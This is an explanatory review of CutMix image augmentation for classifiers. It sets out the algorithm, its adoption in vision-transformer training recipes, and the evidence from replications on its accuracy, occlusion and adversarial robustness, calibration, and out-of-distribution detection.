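# CutMix image augmentation and the evidence on its robustness and calibration

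## How CutMix works and where it is used

CutMix is a data augmentation method for image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" or "cat". Data augmentation alters the training images, for instance by flipping or cropping them, to add variety. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and blends the two labels in proportion to the area each image occupies.

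Yun, Han and colleagues presented CutMix at the International Conference on Computer Vision in October 2019. The six researchers worked at Clova AI Research (part of the Korean internet company NAVER), LINE Plus and Yonsei University. They reported that CutMix gave higher accuracy than rival methods, improved resistance to altered images and reduced overconfidence.

### The methods behind it

CutMix combines two older techniques. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) describes one of them, Cutout, which blanks out a square at a random place in each training image and leaves the label unchanged. Objects in real photographs are often partly hidden, and a network that recognises dogs only by their faces will fail when the face is out of view. DeVries and Taylor first masked the parts of each image that most strongly activated the network,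 then found that removing a region of fixed size at a random position worked just as well. For CIFAR-10, which contains 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, they settled on a 16×16 square, which removes up to a quarter of the picture. They found it critical to good performance to let the square extend past the edge of the image because, they argue, the network needs some examples in which most of the picture is visible.

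Mixup blends two whole images instead. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, average the images pixel by pixel and average their labels with the same weights:

x̃ = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B

ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

Here x_A and x_B are the two images, and each label y is a list of numbers with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The mixing ratio λ is the first image's share of the mix. It is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how strongly the images mix. A small α puts most ratios close to 0 or 1, so that one image dominates, while α = 1 makes every ratio equally likely. On ImageNet, the standard collection of about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues got the best results with α between 0.1 and 0.4, while large values caused underfitting.

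Yun and colleagues objected that Cutout discards pixels the network could have learned from, and that Mixup, which keeps every pixel, blends two images into one that is "locally ambiguous and unnatural". CutMix removes a region of the image, as Cutout does, but fills it with part of another image and blends the two labels, as Mixup does.

A fourth method, label smoothing, is used with CutMix in many training recipes and changes only the label. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it to keep networks from becoming overconfident on the training data. It moves a small share ε of the label from the true class and spreads it evenly over all K classes, so the true class receives 1 − ε + ε/K and each other class receives ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the true class gets 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001. Label smoothing and CutMix both train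 the network towards probabilities below 100%, which is relevant to later questions about confidence.

### The algorithm

The label equation is the same as Mixup's. The image equation replaces the average with a mask M, a grid the size of the image that holds 0 inside the pasted rectangle and 1 everywhere else:

x̃ = M ⊙ x_A + (1 − M) ⊙ x_B

ỹ = λy_A + (1 − λ)y_B

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so each pixel of the result comes wholly from one image or wholly from the other. For images of width W and height H, the steps are these:

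1. Shuffle a copy of the current batch of training images, which gives each image a random partner.
2. Draw λ uniformly between 0 and 1 (Yun and colleagues set α = 1 in all their main experiments).
3. Draw the centre of a box uniformly over the image.
4. Set the box's width to W√(1 − λ) and its height to H√(1 − λ), so that its area is a share 1 − λ of the image.
5. Cut off any part of the box that lies outside the image, and round to whole pixels.
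6. Copy the partner's pixels within the box into the same place in the first image.
7. Recompute λ as 1 minus the share of the image that the box really covers, and mix the labels with this new value.

Implementers should calculate the box sides with the equation in the paper's main text. The appendix pseudocode omits the factors W and H, so following it literally would give a box less than one pixel wide.

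For example, CutMix might paste a box from a cat image into a 224×224-pixel image of a dog, with λ = 0.64. The box is meant to cover 1 − λ = 0.36 of the image, so each side is √0.36 = 0.6 times 224, or about 134 pixels. If the box is in the middle of the image, all of it fits, and the label becomes about 64% dog and 36% cat. If its centre is halfway down and 20 pixels from the left edge, the box extends about 47 pixels beyond that edge. Clipping leaves 87×134 pixels, about 23% of the image, so the label becomes 77% dog and 23% cat. At the extreme, a box centred on a corner loses three quarters of its area, and the label becomes 91% dog.

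With λ drawn uniformly, the pasted image would cover half the frame on average if the box were never clipped. Clipping reduces that average, taken over all box sizes and positions, to about 32%. The first image therefore usually covers most of the frame, and the recomputed λ is no longer uniformly distributed.

The table sets the four methods side by side for the same dog.

| Method | Image the network receives | Label |
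|---|---|---|
| Cutout | Dog with a blank square | Dog 1 |
| Mixup, λ = 0.64 | Dog and cat superimposed | Dog 0.64, cat 0.36 |
| CutMix, λ = 0.64, box in the centre | Dog with a rectangle of the cat picture | Dog 0.64, cat 0.36 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1, 1,000 classes | Unaltered dog | Dog 0.9001, every other class 0.0001 |

Training then uses the usual cross-entropy loss, with each class weighted by its share of the label. In the centred example, the loss is 0.64 times the penalty for missing the dog plus 0.36 times the penalty for missing the cat. This loss is lowest when the network gives the two classes probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36, so a confident answer of "dog" is penalised even though a dog fills most of the frame. The weighting assumes that area is a fair guide to content, but a pasted rectangle may contain nothing but sky. *SMMix* (2022) is one of several works that try to correct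 the resulting mismatch between image and label.

### Adoption in training recipes

CutMix takes about a dozen lines of code, requires no change to the network, and is used only during training. It spread largely through training recipes for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into small patches and relate every patch to every other. Transformers need more data or heavier augmentation than older convolutional networks because they have fewer built-in assumptions about images.

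*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced DeiT, a recipe for training a transformer on ImageNet alone. It uses CutMix at α = 1.0 and Mixup at α = 0.8, together with label smoothing, random erasing of image regions and RandAugment, a set of random colour and shape changes. The base model classified 81.8% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. An earlier transformer of the same size, trained without CutMix or Mixup, had reached 77.9% even with larger input images. The two recipes differ in many other settings, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of CutMix. DeiT's developers built on timm, an open-source library of image models and training code. *SMMix* lists ten later transformer designs whose developers started from the DeiT recipe, including its use of CutMix.

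CutMix is used to train both vision transformers and convolutional networks. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) simplified the training recipe for vision transformers, dropping RandAugment and random erasing but keeping CutMix. It uses CutMix at α = 1.0 in all three of its procedures: training on ImageNet, pre-training on a version about ten times larger, and the fine-tuning that follows. It uses Mixup only in the first. *DeiT III* also adapted ideas from a recipe by Wightman and colleagues for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. That recipe combines CutMix at 1.0 with a much weaker Mixup at 0.2.

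The evidence for preferring CutMix to Mixup is less consistent. *OpenMixup* (2022), a software toolbox and benchmark for mixing methods, compares the two on ImageNet under simpler training settings. Across nine combinations of ResNet-type network and training length, their accuracies are within about one percentage point of each other, and Mixup is ahead in six, sometimes only slightly. For transformers, the evidence leans towards CutMix. *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding* (2024) reports that CutMix clearly improved the accuracy of transformers trained in timm with DeiT-style settings, and that adding Mixup to CutMix lowered it. The proposed explanation is that averaging two images reduces their contrast, so the training images differ statistically from the whole images the network is later given, while pasting leaves individual pixels unchanged.

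These choices were all based on accuracy. The DeiT developers, for example, judged their models by their accuracy on ImageNet, on relabelled and newly collected versions of its test images, and on other datasets after fine-tuning. Wide use is therefore good evidence that CutMix is convenient and improves accuracy in long, heavily augmented training runs. It is not evidence that CutMix makes networks more reliable, because a more accurate network can still be too confident when it is wrong, or change its answer when the pixels are altered slightly.

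### How researchers measure accuracy and reliability

The basic measure is top-1 error, the percentage of test images for which the model's highest-scoring class is wrong. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage for which it is right. Both are usually measured on clean images that resemble the training data, whereas robustness tests use altered images.

#### Attacks and corruptions

An adversarial attack looks for a small change to an image that makes the network fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes how the loss L would respond to a change in each pixel value, then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

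x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Each change to a pixel value may be invisible, but an image has many thousands of these values, and the effects of the changes on the network's output add up. Goodfellow and colleagues changed an ImageNet classifier's prediction by shifting each pixel value by the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store.

FGSM takes a single step and treats the loss as a straight slope. That is exact for a simple linear classifier but only an approximation for a deep network, where the slope can change direction a short way from the original image. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α (unrelated to the α of the Beta distribution), recomputes the slope each time, and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside the set S of permitted changes:

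xᵗ⁺¹ = Π_{x+S}(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how reliable this search is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, and they conjectured that other attacks using the same slope information would not do much better. These experiments support PGD's reliability but do not guarantee it. PGD is still a far more demanding test than FGSM, which underestimates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case (*Geometry Is Not Robustness*, 2026), so a network that withstands FGSM may still fail under PGD.

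Most damage to real images does not come from an attacker. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C to measure average performance under such damage. It applies 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The mean corruption error, or mCE, compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet, an older network. For each corruption type, it divides the network's total error over the five levels by AlexNet's, then averages the 15 ratios and expresses the result as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100.

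This score partly reflects accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is well below AlexNet's, but its error on clean images is also far lower, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how much each network's performance drops on corrupted images, they found almost no improvement from AlexNet to the ResNets. An augmentation method can likewise lower mCE by raising clean accuracy. The same caution applies to occlusion tests, which hide part of a test image, usually behind a black square.

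#### Confidence

A classifier gives each answer a probability, and it is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a small network from the 1990s was nearly calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a modern 110-layer network was more accurate but much too confident. They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which uses a single number to adjust the confidences after training. Any calibration benefit from CutMix should therefore be compared with the benefit from temperature scaling.

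The usual summary score is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts n predictions into groups Bₘ of similar confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each group, and weights each gap by the group's size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a network makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 48 right. Its accuracy on these is 80%, ten points below its confidence. It makes another 40 predictions at 60% confidence and gets 28 right, so its accuracy is 70%, ten points above its confidence. Weighting each gap by its share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.10. ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally. If the gaps kept their signs, they would nearly cancel, leaving an average overconfidence of 0.02. Because CutMix trains networks towards less certain answers, a high ECE may mean that the network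 has become underconfident.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tests whether a network's confidence can separate familiar images from images unlike its training data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the standard baseline, which classifies an image as familiar if the network's highest class probability exceeds a threshold. AUROC, a common score, is the probability that a random familiar image receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. Another score is the share of unfamiliar images rejected when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

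A classifier's confidence can be useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs even when it is poorly calibrated. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. Its confidence on real digits was usually even higher, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. Conversely, a training method may bring average confidence into line with accuracy on familiar images but leave the network just as confident about noise.

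## What the 2019 paper tested and found

Yun and colleagues devoted most of their experiments to accuracy and to locating objects within images, and covered robustness and confidence last. In their conference talk, they discussed accuracy, localization and transfer to other tasks, and referred the audience to their poster for further experiments. They measured robustness only on ImageNet networks and confidence only on CIFAR-100 networks, so no single network underwent both kinds of test.

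### Accuracy

For the main experiment, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. They chose this long schedule because Cutout, Mixup and CutMix all need more epochs to converge. For CIFAR-100, they trained PyramidNet-200, a deep convolutional network with 26.8 million parameters, also for 300 epochs. They ran each method three times and averaged the results. The table gives top-1 error in percent, and "baseline" means ordinary cropping and flipping alone.

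| Training method | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 23.68 | 16.45 |
| Cutout | 22.93 | 16.53 |
| Mixup | 22.58 | 15.63 |
| CutMix | 21.40 | 14.47 |

CutMix reduced ResNet-50's error to slightly below the 21.69% published for ResNet-152, a network with more than twice as many parameters. It also lowered error from 21.87% to 20.17% for ResNet-101, and from 23.14% to 20.11% for ResNet-110, a small network trained on CIFAR-100.

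These figures are the best that each network reached at any point in training. Yun and colleagues chose that point using the same images on which they report the error, so every figure is slightly optimistic. This probably did not favour CutMix, because the baseline's error began to rise after epoch 150, when the learning rate was cut, while the error with CutMix kept falling. Comparing the final networks might well have shown a larger gap.

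The strength of the competing methods matters more. *AutoMix* (2021), which introduced a rival mixing method, retested CutMix using the median accuracy of the last ten epochs, averaged over three runs. After 300 epochs, CutMix lowered ResNet-50's error from 22.65% to 21.31%, a gain of 1.3 points, compared with 2.3 in the 2019 paper. The CutMix result is almost the same in both papers, so the difference comes from the baseline, which *AutoMix* trained to a lower error with a smoother learning-rate schedule. After 100 epochs, the gain was 0.3 points. On the smaller ResNet-18, CutMix raised the error by 0.8 points after 300 epochs.

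CutMix's lead over Mixup also shrank, from 1.2 points to about 0.25. Yun and colleagues had tried Mixup only at α = 0.5 and α = 1.0, above the range of 0.1 to 0.4 that Zhang and colleagues recommended for ImageNet. The *AutoMix* team chose the best of five values, from 0.2 to 4, for each method. CutMix therefore improves large networks in long training runs, but its advantage over a well-tuned alternative is smaller than the one reported in 2019.

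#### Which parts of the method matter

Yun and colleagues also changed one element of CutMix at a time and retrained PyramidNet-200 on CIFAR-100.

| Version | Top-1 error (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline, no CutMix | 16.45 |
| Standard CutMix, labels mixed by area | 14.47 |
| Label always half and half | 15.17 |
| Single label, from the image with the larger share | 15.89 |
| Box of fixed size, 16×16 pixels | 14.97 |
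| Box position concentrated near the centre | 15.95 |

Pasting alone, with a single label, lowers the error by only 0.56 points. Also mixing the labels by area lowers it by 1.98 points in total, so most of the benefit depends on the label. Half-and-half labels still lower the error by 1.28 points, even though they are often far from the true proportions, so including both classes in the label seems to matter more than getting their shares exactly right.

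The position of the box matters about as much as the label. Concentrating boxes near the centre removes three quarters of the gain, even though the labels are still weighted by area. Yun and colleagues did not test why. They also tried six values of α between 0.1 and 4. All beat the baseline, and α = 1 was best.

### Localization and transfer to other tasks

A network trained only to name the bird in a picture can also be used to locate it. Class activation mapping (CAM) produces a heat map of how much each part of the image contributes to the score for a class, and researchers draw a box around the hottest area. This task is called weakly supervised object localization because the training labels contain no positions. Yun and colleagues expected CutMix to help, since a network that is often shown only part of an object should learn to use more of the object's parts.

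In the localization test, an answer counted as correct if the class was right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes exceeded half of the area they covered together. With ResNet-50, CutMix raised the percentage of correct answers from 49.4% to 54.8% on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and from 46.3% to 47.3% on ImageNet.

Junsuk Choe, Seong Joon Oh and Sanghyuk Chun, three of the six CutMix researchers, later took part in a re-test that did not uphold the gain. *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020) identifies several flaws in earlier comparisons:

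- The usual score combines two abilities, so a network that names more birds correctly gains points without drawing better boxes.
- The box depends on the heat level at which it is drawn. Yun and colleagues had fixed this at 15% of the maximum, but the best level varies with the network and the dataset.
- Researchers had tuned their methods with differing amounts of position data, which the task is supposed to do without.

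The re-test scored only the boxes for the correct class, each at its best heat level. Every method had the same tuning images and 30 random trials of its settings, on three networks and three datasets. CutMix averaged 0.1 points above plain CAM. Its results ranged from 3.4 points better to 5.4 points worse, with both extremes on the bird photographs. On an improved measure, the final CutMix networks scored 0.3 points below plain CAM. In an extended version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), CutMix was 0.5 points below, with a lower average on each of the three datasets.

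However, *AutoMix* reports that CutMix improved localization on the bird photographs by 1.9 points with ResNet-18 and 3.8 points with ResNeXt-50, also using a score that ignores classification errors. These results cover two networks on one dataset, whereas the re-test covered nine combinations. CutMix may help localization in particular settings, but the 2019 results are not good evidence of a general gain.

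Yun and colleagues also used their ImageNet networks as the starting point for object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture. They scored the detectors on the Pascal VOC dataset by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and places boxes accurately. Starting from a CutMix network raised the score from 76.7 to 77.6 for the SSD detector and from 75.6 to 76.7 for Faster R-CNN. Starting from a Mixup network lowered the scores by 0.1 and 1.7, respectively. CutMix also improved image captioning, raising BLEU-4, a measure of overlap with human-written captions, from 22.9 to 24.9.

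*ResizeMix* (2020), which introduced another variant of CutMix, reports similar detection gains on Pascal VOC, of 0.5 and 0.9 points. But on the larger MS-COCO dataset, the score fell by 0.2 with SSD and rose by 0.1 with Faster R-CNN, so the benefit doesn't clearly extend beyond Pascal VOC.

### Robustness

All the robustness tests used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They covered adversarial attack, occlusion and images mixed from two classes.

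#### Adversarial attack

Yun and colleagues attacked each network using FGSM with full access to the network. The attack changed every pixel value by 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0–255 scale. The table shows the percentage of validation images that each network still classified correctly.

| Training method | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.2 |
| Cutout | 11.5 |
| Mixup | 24.4 |
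| CutMix | 31.0 |

The gain of almost 23 points is ten times the gain on clean images, so better clean accuracy cannot explain it. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) also reports that CutMix beat the baseline under FGSM on ImageNet.

FGSM, a one-step attack, found a damaging change for most of the images, so the CutMix network's accuracy is at most 31.0% against any attacker allowed changes of that size. The remaining images may not be safe, because FGSM can fail when the slope at the original image points in an unhelpful direction, even though a damaging change lies close by. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations dated three months before the CutMix paper first appeared, warns researchers never to use FGSM as the only attack.

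*Manifold Mixup* (2018) describes a version of Mixup that blends the network's internal representations. Yun and colleagues later compared this method with CutMix. On CIFAR-10, it had raised accuracy under FGSM from 36.3% to 77.5% but brought no significant improvement against PGD. A network trained to resist PGD scored only 56.1% under FGSM, so a network with little real protection can score higher under FGSM than one trained to resist attacks. Later PGD results for CutMix are also poor. In *AugRmixAT* (2022), a CutMix network had 2.75% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under 20-step PGD on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

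#### Occlusion and mixed images

For the occlusion tests, Yun and colleagues either put a black square over the centre of each image or blacked out everything except a central square. They varied the size of the square from 0 to the full 224 pixels. In both tests, CutMix and Cutout lowered the error substantially, while Mixup helped only a little.

The 2019 paper presented these results as curves, but Chun, Oh and colleagues, members of the same team, later gave exact figures for one case in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020). They covered the central quarter of each ImageNet picture with a black square. The error was 46.0% for the baseline, 44.2% for Mixup, 30.1% for CutMix and 29.7% for Cutout. Compared with clean images, the square added 22 percentage points to the baseline's error and only 8.5 to CutMix's, so CutMix did improve robustness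 to hidden content.

CutMix networks were trained on images partly covered by rectangles from other pictures, not on the blank squares used to train Cutout networks. Their resistance therefore extends to a kind of covering that was absent from their training. But both kinds hide a rectangular part of the object, so the result provides little evidence about damage that affects the whole picture.

The last test used images mixed from two classes. Yun and colleagues drew 50,000 pairs of validation images, combined each pair by blending or pasting, and counted an error when the network named neither class. Training with Mixup or CutMix lowered the error on both kinds of mixture, while Cutout made almost no difference. Training with CutMix therefore helped with blended images, even though it included none. But photographs rarely look like either kind of mixture, so this result has limited practical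 value.

#### What "input corruptions" means

Yun and colleagues state in their abstract that CutMix improves robustness against "input corruptions", by which they mean the tests above. The paper does not test common corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean them. When Chun and colleagues ran such a test, CutMix alone did not improve on the baseline.

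### Overconfidence

Yun and colleagues also concluded, from a test of OOD detection, that CutMix "significantly alleviates the over-confidence" of a network. They tested PyramidNet-200 networks trained on CIFAR-100, using Hendrycks and Gimpel's standard detector, which applies a threshold to the network's confidence. The unfamiliar images came from seven sets. Five contain photographs: a cropped and a resized version of both TinyImageNet and LSUN (a collection of scenes), and iSUN. The other two contain random noise, one uniform and one Gaussian.

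In the paper's headline result, CutMix raised the average share of unfamiliar images that the detector rejected from 26.3% to 69.0% across the seven sets, with the threshold set to keep 95% of familiar images. The noise sets strongly affect that average, so the table gives averages for the five photograph sets alone, for both this measure and AUROC, calculated from the per-set results in the paper's appendix.

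| Training method | Rejected, all seven sets (%) | Rejected, photographs only (%) | AUROC, all seven sets (%) | AUROC, photographs only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 26.3 | 34.7 | 87.3 | 86.2 |
| Mixup | 11.8 | 16.5 | 49.3 | 64.1 |
| Cutout | 18.8 | 26.3 | 68.7 | 84.2 |
| CutMix | 69.0 | 56.6 | 94.4 | 92.3 |

The two noise sets account for about 63% of the total improvement across all seven sets, and without them the average gain in rejected images falls from 42.7 points to 21.9. The remaining gain is still large, and CutMix improved on the baseline for every photograph set, by 13.0 to 28.5 points. However, the CutMix network would still accept about 43% of the unfamiliar photographs.

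The noise results are extreme partly because of how the rejection score works. The baseline rejected none of the uniform noise images, yet its AUROC on them was 89.2%, so it usually assigned noise lower confidence than real photographs. This would happen if all the noise images received nearly the same confidence, just above the threshold. A small drop in that confidence would then raise the rejection rate from 0% to 100%, as happened with CutMix. AUROC, which does not depend on a single threshold, rose by 10.6 points on the same images. Its average gain across datasets was similar with the noise sets (7.1 points) and without them (6.0).

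The recalculation also weakens Yun and colleagues' conclusion that Cutout makes overconfidence worse. Cutout's average AUROC is 18.6 points below the baseline over all seven sets but only 2.0 points below on photographs, so most of its apparent harm comes from the noise sets. Mixup, which they also concluded makes overconfidence worse, is far below the baseline in both averages.

None of these tests measures calibration. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection depends on the order of a network's confidences, whereas calibration depends on their actual values. If every confidence were multiplied by 0.8, the detector would separate familiar from unfamiliar images equally well, but a prediction once made at 90% confidence would now be made at 72%. That change would affect expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues had popularised two years earlier. The 2019 paper does not report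 ECE, though Chun and colleagues measured it separately. The OOD results support the claim that CutMix made a network's confidence better at separating familiar from unfamiliar images on CIFAR-100, which is narrower than the claim about overconfidence.

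## Later tests of robustness, calibration and OOD detection

Chun and colleagues, the same six researchers who developed CutMix, presented a wider set of tests at a workshop in 2019 and posted the paper in 2020. They added tests of robustness to common corruptions and measured expected calibration error (ECE). They ran every test on CIFAR-100 models that again used the PyramidNet-200 architecture.

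Two other groups later tested CutMix on CIFAR-100 while proposing alternatives to it. *PIXMIX* (Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proposed mixing training images with fractals and other intricate pictures. *RandoMix* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proposed choosing at random among four mixing methods, including CutMix. Both groups used Wide ResNets, which are convolutional networks with broad layers. The table gives each result in percent, first without CutMix and then with it. Lower is better in every row except the last.

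| CIFAR-100 test | Chun and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images | 16.45 → 14.23 | 19.27 → 17.46 | 21.3 → 20.3 |
| Error under common corruptions | 45.11 → 49.83 | 49.42 → 52.91 | 50.0 → 51.5 |
| Error under FGSM | 84.20 → 88.88 | 84.63 → 84.70 | – |
| Error under PGD | – | – | 96.8 → 97.0 |
| Error under occlusion | 72.19 → 32.16 | 42.50 → 33.44 | – |
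| Calibration error, clean images | 8.00 → 4.92 | – | 14.6 → 12.2 |
| OOD detection error | 18.05 → 10.95 | – | – |
| OOD detection AUROC | – | – | 77.7 → 74.4 |

CutMix's creators and its rivals have opposite interests in these results, so the findings they agree on carry some weight. All three groups found that CutMix raised error under common corruptions, and both groups that tested occlusion found a large benefit.

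### Common corruptions

On CIFAR-100, CutMix improved networks' performance on clean images but worsened it on corrupted ones. The harm depends on the type of corruption, since CutMix lowered the error from 52.0% to 49.6% on a second set of distortions that Hendrycks and colleagues also tested.

On ImageNet, CutMix barely changed the mean corruption error (mCE), which rose from 77.55 to 78.29 in tests by Chun and colleagues and fell from 78.2 to 77.8 in tests by Hendrycks and colleagues. In the tests by Chun and colleagues, CutMix improved the score for blur by 1.8 points and for weather by 0.9, but worsened it for noise by 2.3 and for digital distortions by 3.7.

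Mixup did better than the baseline in all five of these comparisons on CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, with an ImageNet mCE of about 72 in both studies. This is probably because Mixup's blending changes contrast and texture across the whole image, as noise and fog do, while CutMix's pasting leaves most of each image's texture intact. Liu and colleagues, who combined four methods, likewise found that blending helped against noise and pasting helped against occlusion.

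Hendrycks and colleagues also tested CutMix on ImageNet-R, which shows familiar objects as paintings, cartoons, sculptures and toys. The error rose from 63.8% to 66.5%. CutMix also made predictions less stable when an image changed gradually, for example by tilting or growing brighter. On CIFAR-100, the chance that the predicted class changed between frames rose from 10.7% to 12.0%.

### Adversarial attacks

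Chun and colleagues report that CutMix lowered FGSM error on ImageNet from 91.85% to 69.04%, but these figures appear to come from the 2019 measurement rather than a replication. On CIFAR-100, the same team found that CutMix raised FGSM error, while Liu and colleagues found no real change.

Even on ImageNet, little of CutMix's reduction in FGSM error is specific to pasting. Label smoothing, which leaves the images unchanged, lowered the error to 73.60% by itself, achieving four fifths of CutMix's improvement.

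The gain disappears against PGD. Hendrycks and colleagues ran the attack for 20 steps and limited each pixel change to 2/255, a quarter of the size allowed in the FGSM tests. On CIFAR-100, the CutMix network misclassified 97.0% of the attacked images, slightly more than the baseline. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to zero for every method they tested.

#### CutMix within adversarial training

The usual defence against such attacks is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. At each step, PGD searches the set S of permitted changes for the change δ that raises the loss L most. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked image:

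min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here f is the network, and E is the average over training images x and their labels y. Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images begins to fall partway through training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Three earlier teams had found that data augmentation did not help, even though it should.

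Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that it does help in combination with weight averaging. This technique keeps a running average θ′ of the weights, which replaces the final weights at test time:

θ′ ← τθ′ + (1 − τ)θ

With τ = 0.999, each step moves the average a thousandth of the way towards the current weights. Without averaging, CutMix's best accuracy under attack was about the same as ordinary cropping's, but it did not decline later in training. Rebuffi and colleagues argue that averaging works best when accuracy stays steady, because it then combines many versions of the network that perform equally well but make different mistakes.

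With weight averaging, CutMix raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 3.06 percentage points over cropping, while Mixup raised it by 0.91. The best CutMix network reached 60.07% accuracy against pixel changes of up to 8/255, compared with 57.20% for the previous best network trained without extra data. The attacks combined several searches of 100 or 200 steps with repeated restarts, so these results are much stronger evidence of robustness than an FGSM score.

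CutMix looks less useful without weight averaging. In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022) added it to standard PGD training of ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10. When they pasted the images together before computing the attack, accuracy fell from 74.9% to 62.6% on clean images and from 42.1% to 40.7% under PGD, but rose from 40.6% to 48.4% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. An attacker can choose whichever method works best, and the lowest accuracy under any attack they tested was 40.6% without CutMix and 40.7% with it, so CutMix gave no real protection.

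### Real and artificial occlusion

The large gains against occlusion were all measured on images with black blocks drawn over them, whereas real objects are hidden by fences, leaves and one another. For *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024), Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues built a test from about 88,000 video crops of 23 kinds of object, grouped by how much of the object is hidden. They also covered fully visible objects with plain or patterned boxes, or with objects cut out of other photographs. The table shows accuracy in percent, without and with CutMix, when more than half of the object is hidden. ResNeXt-50 is a convolutional network, while DeiT-B and Swin-B are transformers.

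| Network | Real occlusion | Black box | Pasted object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 49.6 → 48.0 | 57.4 → 55.6 | 51.0 → 54.5 |
| DeiT-B | 57.4 → 56.7 | 74.8 → 76.6 | 73.1 → 74.0 |
| Swin-B | 59.4 → 58.1 | 78.5 → 78.0 | 69.8 → 72.6 |

CutMix slightly lowered accuracy under real occlusion in all three networks. When less than half of the object was hidden, it lowered accuracy in two and made no difference in DeiT-B. But it improved accuracy in all three when a pasted object covered part of the image, at both levels of occlusion. CutMix training images also contain pieces of other photographs, so the networks may have learned to handle pasted material rather than hidden objects in general.

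Kassaw and colleagues conclude that artificial occlusion is a reasonable substitute for real occlusion when ranking models. However, their ranking mostly reflects large gaps between architectures, and they caution that artificial occlusion is better suited to large differences. CutMix changed accuracy under real occlusion by less than three points, and artificial occlusion can give the wrong direction for a change that small.

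The study has two limitations. It used CutMix only while fine-tuning networks already trained on ImageNet, which may be too late to change how they recognise partly hidden objects. The pre-trained DeiT-B may already have been trained with CutMix, since the standard DeiT recipe includes it. On a smaller set chosen for comparison with human volunteers, with only 184 images at each level of occlusion, CutMix helped DeiT-B under real occlusion but hurt ResNeXt-50.

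### Calibration

Chun and colleagues found that CutMix lowered ECE on CIFAR-100 from 8.00% to 4.92%, but label smoothing alone lowered it further, to 2.51%. Using both gave 7.91%, almost as high as using neither. The researchers' explanation is that mixed labels already lower the network's confidence, and label smoothing then makes it too low. Adding label smoothing to Mixup raised ECE by more, from 7.89% to 15.20%.

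Hendrycks and colleagues measured calibration by root-mean-square (RMS) error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. The table shows their results in percent.

| Test images | Baseline | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 14.6 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 31.2 | 13.0 | 29.3 |
| ImageNet, clean | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
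| ImageNet-C | 12.0 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 19.7 | 44.6 | 43.5 |

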